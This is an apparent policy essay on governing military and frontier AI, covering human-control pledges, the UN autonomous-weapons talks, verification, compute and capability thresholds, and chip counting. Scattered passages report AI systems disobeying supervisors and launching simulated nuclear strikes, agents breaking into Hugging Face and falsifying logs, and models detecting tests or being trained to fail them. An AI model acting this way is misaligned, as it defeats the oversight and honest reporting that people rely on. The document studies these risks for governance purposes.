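Earlier in November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command. The United States and China already had a narrow understanding on human judgement. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this point in their accounts of the meeting.

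Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system, so the 2024 statement rests on trust and self-interest. The self-interest is considerable, because few leaders would willingly give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. Fujimoto and Benz add that a state may also want its enemies to keep humans in charge. It can want this without trusting those humans, as long as it thinks a fully autonomous system would be more dangerous.

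They illustrate the value of human control with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer responsible for reporting incoming missiles. In September 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to detect five American missiles, launched one after another. Petrov should have notified his superiors, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

The episode also exposes a gap in the 2024 statement, which covers the final decision but not the software used to inform leaders beforehand. The error in this case was in the warning. If Petrov had passed it on and Soviet leaders had launched missiles in response, humans would have made the decision, and the Soviet Union would have kept a pledge like that of 2024. The United States is already expanding AI's role in the stage before the decision. Its plan to link the command systems of all its forces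 relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and Fujimoto and Benz note that one strand of the plan includes nuclear command, control and communications.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described a much broader understanding. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, reported this alongside the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report of the meeting, likewise says Xi spoke of human control over AI in general, and it mentions no agreement on military decisions.

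The two accounts are compatible, but they would commit China to different things. According to Bessent, both leaders accepted a rule for their armed forces, whereas Xinhua reported that Xi urged a general aim, which a government could claim to meet by regulating chatbots. The 2024 statement covers a narrower subject than either account, but it is more useful as a commitment because both governments described it in the same way. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's account, other states have little reason to treat the rule as a Chinese obligation.

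Bessent's wording is also vague. If humans took part in every military decision that AI made, a separate rule for major actions would be unnecessary. The separate rule suggests that some autonomy would be acceptable in minor actions, but nobody has said which actions count as major. The threshold could lie between a single drone strike and a large raid, or between conventional and nuclear war. "Taking part" is a weak requirement too, since an officer who switches on a swarm of drones in the morning has taken part in whatever it attacks that afternoon.

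American policy elsewhere better indicates what Washington would accept. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. A promise of human control does little to constrain governments if each defines the term for itself and can change the definition later. At the APEC meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

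Formal authority also does not guarantee that a system will obey. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which some language models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. The scenarios were invented, and no army is known to have given a model such power. Still, the results suggest that a serious pledge would have to cover both who is formally in charge and how a weapon is built, so that software cannot act without a person's approval.

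### The talks on autonomous weapons

A ban or binding restrictions would go further than a pledge. The UN talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Armed drones that can strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, according to activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), although armies have not yet deployed them widely.

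The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members and separate protocols for several kinds of weapon. According to Kommersant's *WP*, a Russian report, a group of government experts began work on autonomous weapons in 2017 and produced non-binding principles in 2019. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

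The experts met again in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to finish a draft text. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors. The *Washington Post* reported the changes, citing documents and three people familiar with the discussions, and the campaign group Human Rights Watch separately described further cuts. IANS relays both accounts.

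| What the draft lost | What the provision would have added |
|---|---|
| A requirement that weapons operate predictably and reliably | A standard against which to test a weapon before use |
| Human review, before an attack, of targets identified by AI | A definite step that a commander either took or skipped |
| References to explainability and traceability | A way to reconstruct a decision and find out who was responsible |
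| References to design and development | Coverage of a weapon before it reaches the battlefield |
| A requirement to consider ethics | A reason for restraint beyond legal duty |
| International law in general, now only humanitarian law | Protection from other bodies of law, such as human rights law |

The revised text kept the statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and the restrictions on systems that cannot operate within the laws of war. Most of the provisions removed would have made a violation easier to recognise. It is easier for an investigator to establish whether somebody reviewed a target before an attack than whether a commander exercised "control and judgement", which is much more a matter of opinion.

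The states that wanted stronger rules hoped to recover at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. About 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

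Other positions are harder to determine. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, reports that China, Iran, Ukraine and the European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were at least open to one. It also lists Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among the countries that opposed new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. The two statements are consistent only if those governments were willing to discuss a protocol but hoped for something weaker. China's openness is equally hard to interpret, because Beijing risked nothing by expressing it while Russia was certain to object.

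*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), by Magnus Løvold of the pro-treaty group Lex International, describes how the wording changed over the week. The majority first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument". During Friday night the majority gave up the protocol in stages, accepting first an instrument with a presumption that it would become a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia refused both that phrase and the word "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed.

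On 21 November the conference therefore agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group of experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. It is, but the text does not commit any state to one, and Russia or the United States can block one again in 2028.

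Accounts differ on how to divide the blame. Løvold's title names both Russia and the United States, and the September changes support him. But diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks at the November conference while the American delegates looked for a compromise. Reuters also attributed the weak outcome to Russian opposition. The United States did not want a binding treaty, but Russia seems to have been the state that ruled out even negotiating.

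The American delegation told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week. Washington was thus willing to endorse the principle in talks between the two leaders while resisting a treaty that would make it law. The leaders' version has no agreed text, so nobody could accuse the United States of breaking it.

Supporters of an instrument on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee vote. The CCW has only 128 members, so at least 35 of those states don't belong to it. In 2008, states that had given up on reaching consensus in the CCW banned cluster munitions through a separate treaty. A treaty made this way could have clear prohibitions, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries that build the most advanced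 autonomous weapons might stay out.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has suggested that a treaty on autonomous weapons should prohibit those with unpredictable effects and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Fujimoto and Benz describe a different proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024), who would ban the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement and have states agree on a scale of autonomy. Lawyers could work with the distinctions in both proposals, but inspectors would find them much harder to apply.

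### Why a violation is hard to see

An armed drone might have a camera, a radio and a small computer. Its software finds what appears to be a tank, sends the picture to an operator and waits for approval before attacking. An engineer could make this weapon autonomous by deleting the instruction to wait. A subtler change would have the drone attack if it received no answer within ten seconds. Neither change would alter the hardware, and the army could copy the new software to thousands of drones.

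An inspector who visited in peacetime would find the supervised version of the drone's software, and reading the code would prove only what was installed that day. A treaty could forbid armies to write the autonomous version at all, but enemies jam radio links, so any army has an excuse to prepare for drones that lose contact with their operators. A government could develop the autonomous version as an emergency measure, keep it off its drones during inspections and install it on the first day of a war.

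Battlefield evidence is ambiguous as well. If a drone attacks without exchanging radio signals, it may have chosen its own target, or an operator may have given it fixed coordinates before take-off or controlled it by cable. Investigators might learn more from a drone captured with its memory intact, but getting one is a matter of luck, and its owner could say that the captors had altered the software.

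Fujimoto and Benz trace the difficulty to what inspectors can measure. The sensor inspectors used under the INF Treaty detected neutrons, so experts from both sides could check its readings against a physical standard. No measurement of a drone can show whether it will wait for permission. Vaynman and Volpe place modern drones among the technologies hardest to limit, which is consistent with this example.

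A state may also be able to break a ban on autonomous weapons as quickly as it can install a file, whereas building missiles beyond a treaty limit gives others months or years to notice. If treaty members waited for proof before responding, they would usually be too late. Restrictions on autonomous weapons would have to rely more on reducing the incentive to cheat, or on evidence that builds up during use.

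### Records and confidence-building

Records of human decisions would provide the second kind of evidence. The traceability provision dropped from the September draft was a step toward this but did not specify a method. In one possible design, every attack produces a file with the image the operator saw, the target the software proposed, the name of the person who approved it and the time. The weapon's computer then calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file and sends the hash to an international body. If anyone later altered the file, its hash would no longer match. The army could keep the file secret unless another state challenged the attack, and investigators could then use the hash to check that the file was the original.

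Such a system would catch an army that had no record for a known attack. It could also reveal approvals too fast to be meaningful. According to the *Washington Post*, the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That is one target about every 86 seconds. A single officer could hardly have examined each properly, but 20 officers on duty throughout the day would have had almost half an hour for each. To judge whether human control was real, an investigator would therefore need to know how many people approved the targets and how long each person took, as well as the number of targets.

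A dishonest army could still have a soldier approve everything without looking, falsify records at the time of the attack, or leave out attacks that no outsider knew about. Honest armies would worry that the records would reveal how they find targets and how well their sensors work, so they might refuse access when suspicion was greatest.

The AI system may falsify its records. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators perfect authentication logs while its actual reasoning leads towards a first strike. That case is hypothetical, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did try to falsify logs. The device that records human approvals should therefore be separate from the AI, and the AI should be unable to write to it.

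Fujimoto and Benz define confidence-building measures as those that reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without agreed limits. Horowitz and colleagues proposed them for military AI in 2020. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for full arms control and treat these measures as a tool for the meantime. Governments could explain how they test autonomous weapons, publish the rules their commanders follow, or warn neighbours before an exercise with large numbers of drones. The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, and the exchange of best practices that Bessent expected would be one too.

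Governments can easily accept these transparency measures because each one decides what to reveal, but for the same reason the measures cannot prove much. Other states could learn American policy from the Pentagon's 2023 directive, but not whether American commanders followed it. Openness would help most where two armies are both cautious and each fears that the other is not. It would do little to restrain a government that had decided to use autonomous weapons and was willing to lie about it.

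### Compute limits confined to military systems

Fujimoto and Benz suggest restricting and monitoring the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI, which inspectors could measure, and leaving civilian AI alone. They think a purely military limit could avoid the harm that a general limit on compute might do to innovation, privacy and economic competition. They hypothesize, but have not tested, that compute is more strongly linked to specific risks in military applications than in AI generally. They propose research on how compute affects the abilities involved in autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning, and would build an international monitoring system if the link proved robust.

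The hypothesis looks weakest for autonomous weapons. Suppose that a program for recognising vehicles needs 10 billion arithmetic operations to process a picture, and that training takes three times as many. A developer who trained it on a million pictures, going through the whole set 100 times, would use:

3 × 10^10 operations × 10^6 pictures × 100 passes = 3 × 10^18 FLOP

The frontier training run in the first section's example used more than ten million times as much compute as training the recognition program. One of the 10,000 chips in that example could train the program in about two hours. Any compute limit low enough to prevent such training would also have to cover ordinary office and university computers.

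Turning a supervised drone into an autonomous one takes no extra training, so if the danger lies in removing the human operator, the amount of training compute does not measure it. A limit on training compute might even make some weapons more dangerous, because an army forbidden to train a better recognition program could keep using a worse one, which might mistake more buses for military trucks.

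Compute should matter more for planning and command, which rely on large general models. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, which can take over more of a headquarters' work, but the risk may not rise at the same rate. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger of catastrophic actions. This result doesn't support the idea that better models are automatically safer. It doesn't support the hypothesis either, because the researchers did not set out to vary only training compute.

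An army's compute might also indicate how fast it can fight, since it needs chips to run its models as well as to train them. Suppose that identifying one target requires a large model to process a million fragments of text, at a trillion operations each. A thousand targets would then take 10^21 operations, which about 30 of the example's chips could perform in a day. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that an army could fight very quickly with few enough chips to hide easily.

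A military limit would also need a rule for deciding which compute is military. The chatbot that helped to find targets in Iran came from a commercial company. If the limit counted only training carried out by armed forces, it would miss most of the compute behind that system, and armies could evade it by buying their models from companies. If it counted all the training behind any model that an army used, it would end up covering commercial AI, at least for companies with military customers. Negotiators could still forbid armed forces to use models above a certain size, but verifying which model was running on a secret military network would be much harder than counting chips.

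Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly than anyone has so far. They could train a series of models for the same simulated military task with different amounts of compute, and measure how often each one misidentified a target or escalated a crisis, with and without human approval. If approval made more difference than compute, negotiators would do better to focus on the design of command systems. If compute made more difference than approval for planning models but not for drones, a compute limit might be worth having only for large command systems.

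## Setting thresholds by training compute or by capability

An agreement on frontier development has to specify which systems developers may build freely, which they may build only under supervision, and which they may not build at all. It can use a compute threshold, set at an amount of training compute, or a capability threshold, set at something a system can do, such as copying itself to other computers without help. The danger comes from what a system can do, but officials can measure compute before the system exists.

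### Estimating the size of a training run

Developers reserve their chips before a large training run begins, so they know roughly how much compute it will use. The EU's AI Act relies on this. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company estimates the total before the main run starts and notifies the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross the legal threshold. Capability tests can't give such early notice because the model hasn't been trained yet. The compute total is also hard to dispute, since two engineers with the same records should reach nearly the same number even if they disagree about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

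For many language models, a short formula is enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

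6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them overestimates the training compute.

Chip records provide a second estimate, using the formula in the first section. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used H100 chips for a total of 370,000 hours. At half of each chip's top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors who knew how many chips a site had and how long they ran could compare this estimate with the figure the developer declared. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking reported compute.

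The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the EU's main threshold. This matters little when exceeding the threshold only adds duties. A treaty that banned larger runs would need a stricter rule, such as requiring the top of the estimated range to stay below the limit.

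### Thresholds already in law

| Law | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | Risk assessment, model testing, incident reports and cybersecurity |
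| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Published information about the model and reports of serious safety incidents, with further duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar safety and reporting duties |
| US Executive Order 14110, since revoked | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government |

None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as a standard for additional scrutiny and calls it a light burden because only a few companies can do such runs, and only once or twice a year. Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

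Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides developers into two groups. The EU allows exceptions in both directions. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it lacks the abilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable or has an equivalent impact. Rival states would find this flexibility harder to accept, because each exception would require one to trust the other's judgement.

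### How a fixed line decays

Training runs are growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. A law meant to burden only the leading companies should therefore raise its threshold over time. But algorithmic efficiency is also improving, so developers can reach a given ability with less compute, and a treaty meant to keep a particular ability out of reach has to lower its threshold.

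The rate of decay depends on the yearly gain in efficiency:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly gain)^t

The table applies this to an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today. The last column gives how many chips could complete the training in 80 days, assuming the same kind of chip and share of full speed as in the first section's example.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold | Chips needed after two years |
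|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | Never | About 3,600 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 25 months | About 400 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 15 months | About 100 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 7 months | 1 |

With a 3-fold gain, a violator would still need a cluster that inspectors might find, but with a 60-fold gain it would need only one chip, and a limit on training compute could not be enforced for long.

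The 3-fold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of about 2-fold to 6-fold. The study covered only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

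The 6-fold rate is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k uses three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family in the same way at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone implies a 4-fold yearly reduction and the Llama 3.1 family a 20-fold one, and the full range runs from 1-fold (no reduction) to 50-fold.

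The 60-fold rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wrote the draft treaty that would gather AI chips at declared sites. For each of several capability levels, the study identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how quickly the compute required fell. The weighted average was about 60-fold a year and the median 16-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, so 60-fold is pessimistic even by the author's forecast.

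The method is also unstable, with results for individual levels ranging from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the average relied on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers had compensated for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. When the author repeated the calculation without those models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the claim that they explained the result. The reader also pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. The author accepted this as an important limitation.

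The studies differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, or how little compute followers need to reach a level others have already reached. Followers know that the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's outputs. Ho and Denain excluded models trained to imitate others, and the 2024 study left out everything after pre-training. A treaty's threshold has to hold against followers, so the catch-up rate is the relevant one, and 3-fold is probably too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Negotiators could reasonably plan for 10-fold, provided they also decide what to do if the rate turns out to be 50-fold.

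An agreement might itself slow the decay. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one experiment described by Epoch AI, replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Part of the measured progress may therefore have come from making runs larger, and a cap would stop runs from growing. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers facing a long-term limit on compute might learn to make better use of small runs. The slowdown is plausible, but nobody has yet observed how developers respond to a cap.

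Developers also differ in efficiency at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds differences of up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. If one company needs 10^25 FLOP, another might need only 1.6 × 10^23. A threshold based on what a typical developer needs would therefore be far too high for the most efficient one, whose methods may be secret.

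### What a training total misses

After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to good scores. The formula above misses most of this work if it counts only the pre-training text. The EU's rules include more of it. If a model generates 100 private examples and its developer trains it on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts towards the total.

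Even an accurate count of training compute may not help much, because a little extra training can make a model much more capable. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that training a model to reason at greater length can take very little data and compute. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could gain considerably from another 10^23 and remain below the EU's main threshold. Some draft treaties therefore set a separate, lower limit for any training that follows pre-training. EU law is looser when a company modifies someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the second company could add almost 10^25 more without those duties.

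A model can also become more capable at run time, by reasoning for longer or producing many answers and choosing the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 if the model does more work at run time. He gives no measurements to support these numbers, but they illustrate a gap in the threshold regimes he surveys, none of which attaches any duty to run-time compute. The gap is less serious for a treaty that monitors large data centres. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model that becomes dangerous only with a great deal of run-time compute may need a cluster that inspectors already watch.

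Copying is harder to control. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. If the same ratio held for frontier models, which is uncertain, copying a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take only about 3 × 10^24. The European Commission does not count the teacher's compute toward the copy's total. A treaty could count it, but inspectors would have to prove where the training data came from, and a developer could collect a foreign model's answers over the internet. Negotiators who limit new training would therefore have to consider which powerful models are already available to copy.

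### Writing a capability threshold

A threshold based on what the model can do would avoid all three gaps. To be usable, it has to specify an ability, a test, a passing score and a consequence. For example, negotiators might write that a model crosses the threshold if it copies itself to a second server and keeps running there for a week without human help in at least two of ten attempts. Its developer would then have to stop training and secure the weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives autonomous replication as an example of an ability that could trigger a halt.

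According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already define capability levels that trigger stronger security and controls on release. Each company chooses its own levels, runs the tests and interprets the results. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out. A company can take this precaution on its own, but the members of a treaty that used the same standard would have to agree on how much doubt was enough to stop a rival's project.

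The AI Act uses a relative standard alongside its compute threshold. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the level rises as the field advances. This keeps the standard current, but it does not measure danger. A model that can design a dangerous virus could fall below the standard because newer models had become better at other things, even though it was still just as dangerous. A treaty against a particular danger therefore needs a fixed level of capability.

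### Why test results are hard to rely on

Ho and Denain report that most AI tests become saturated within years or even months of their introduction. Once every strong model scores close to 100%, a test no longer shows which is more capable or how close any of them is to a higher danger level. Their common scale eases this problem because newer tests can extend it. However, it reduces all abilities to one number, and they found signs that some companies' models are better at programming and others at interpreting images. A model that is exceptionally good at biology but little else could have an unremarkable overall score.

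Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to the wording of a question can considerably alter a model's performance. If a high score would stop a project, its developer has reason to use poor instructions, withhold useful tools or train the model to fail on certain subjects. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. After the falsified logs at Hugging Face, testers can't assume that an AI system will be honest with them.

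This weakens a useful rule of thumb from the researcher Luca Righetti, which Scholefield and colleagues describe. Righetti reasons that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for instance, is much easier than guiding a beginner through making a weapon. The reasoning assumes that the tester wants to find out what the model can do, so a low score is weak evidence of safety if the developer wants the model to fail. A convincing demonstration of danger would still count, and Righetti proposes designing tests around results that would persuade policymakers. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make biological weapons with a model's help. Such a trial would take much longer than a written exam, and nobody could safely run it to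 the end.

Developers also get most test results after training, when a dangerous model may already exist. Barnett argues that verifying the deletion of every copy would be prohibitively difficult, because the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A few chips can then run a model that took tens of thousands to train. Developers can test unfinished versions during training or forecast the final model's abilities from smaller models. The Commission accepts such forecasts as evidence when a company contests its classification. Neither method reliably detects an ability that appears suddenly near the end of training.

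Governments would also have to agree on whose tests count and who bears the burden of proof. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. The EU also puts the burden on the developer once a model crosses the compute threshold. Between rivals, either rule is open to abuse, because the accused can withhold access to the model when the accuser has to prove danger, and the accuser can reject whatever evidence of safety the accused has to provide. Technical certification could show that a particular model produced a particular score, but not that the test was a good one.

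### Combining compute and capability

Most designers use training compute to select which models to examine and capability to decide how to regulate them. Scholefield and colleagues, for example, propose a compute threshold above which a network of national safety institutes would audit developers and could pause their work. Designs of this kind differ mainly in which measure determines the final decision.

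| Design | Failure it prevents | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Compute triggers testing, and test results trigger limits | A large but harmless model is banned because of its size | The dangerous model exists before its results arrive |
| As above, but officials can also designate models below the compute line | An efficient or copied model escapes because its training was small | Officials have to learn that the model exists |
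| A compute cap forbids the largest runs, and smaller ones face testing | A very large run produces a dangerous model before anyone can test it | Some useful and harmless models are never built |
| Compute alone triggers limits, and test results are used to adjust the line | A single faulty or manipulated test lets a large project through | The line is wrong until the next adjustment |

The last design, from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would use tests to calibrate the compute threshold. The paper argues that tests should not be the main trigger for a pause because they can't cover unknown ways of failing.

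The right choice depends on how harmful it would be to discover a dangerous capability only after a model has been trained. For a reporting law, a compute threshold that triggers testing is adequate, because officials can impose further duties once the results arrive. If treaty members believe that a model would be dangerous simply by existing, they need a compute cap low enough to prevent its training, and tests can only supplement that cap. If they are wrong about the danger, the cap needlessly forbids models that might have passed every test.

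### Revising the line

The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add new benchmarks without new legislation. Miotti and Wasil propose that treaty members review their threshold at least once a year in Geneva, while AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think a revision might be necessary every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, a threshold that was right at one annual meeting would be six times too high by the next. Members could allow for this by setting the threshold at the level they will need at the end of the year. For a dangerous ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, that would be about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

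Voting rules matter as much as timing. If every change requires consensus, as in the talks on autonomous weapons, a single member can keep an outdated threshold in place. An automatic schedule would prevent this by lowering the threshold every six months unless the members agreed to stop. A state that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade the others. The schedule still has to assume a rate, and if it assumes 6-fold a year when the true rate is 60-fold, the threshold will be ten times too high after a year. The treaty could add an emergency rule that lowers the threshold at once if a model trained below it passes a test for a dangerous ability. This would correct a mistaken forecast before the next review, though too late for the model that triggered the rule.

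Lowering the threshold also makes the agreement more intrusive, because it brings in smaller companies and eventually universities. Barnett expects that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research into more efficient training, as MIRI's draft treaty does. Without such limits, the threshold would eventually fall to a level that nobody could police. At 10^22 FLOP, ten of the example's chips could finish a forbidden run in a month, so inspectors would need to be able to detect groups that small to enforce a ban.

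## Finding and counting AI chips

Nobody can reliably tell from outside a building that it holds ten AI chips, and a hundred are hardly easier to detect. Ten thousand are much harder to hide because they use as much electricity as several thousand homes and turn nearly all of it into heat. Compute visibility therefore depends on the size of the group of chips that outsiders are looking for, which a treaty's threshold determines.

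### How many chips a violation takes

In the first section's example, each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed. At this rate, 10,000 chips reach about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. For a small group, it is more useful to work out the time. Sixteen chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (16 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

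*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in several draft treaties, and MIRI's draft uses both of these numbers. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which are about as fast as the example's chips. Sixteen chips would take five years to reach the banned level, but only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to monitor training runs. A hundred chips would reach the banned level in under ten months. These times will shrink if training becomes more efficient and the members lower the threshold.

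### Counting chips at the factory

Chips are easiest to count before anyone sells them, because so few companies can make them. ASML of the Netherlands is the only manufacturer of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, which makes most of the processors, also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. That memory comes from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An auditor with access to all these companies' records could compare several counts. If the memory makers had shipped enough for 1.2 million AI chips and TSMC had packaged only a million, the auditor would need an explanation for the difference.

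The auditor would also need a common unit, since chips differ greatly in speed. Researchers generally use the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *FAQ* defines as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Chinese production is harder to count from outside the country. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories. These figures describe capacity, and the number of finished AI chips also depends on how much of that capacity is used for them, how many of the chips work and how much memory is available. A treaty that relied on TSMC's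 records would cover most of the world's advanced chips but might miss the Chinese-made ones that worry Washington most.

Factory inspections could narrow the uncertainty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines. They could also examine a sample of half-finished chips to check that the design complied with the agreement.

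### How many chips are missing

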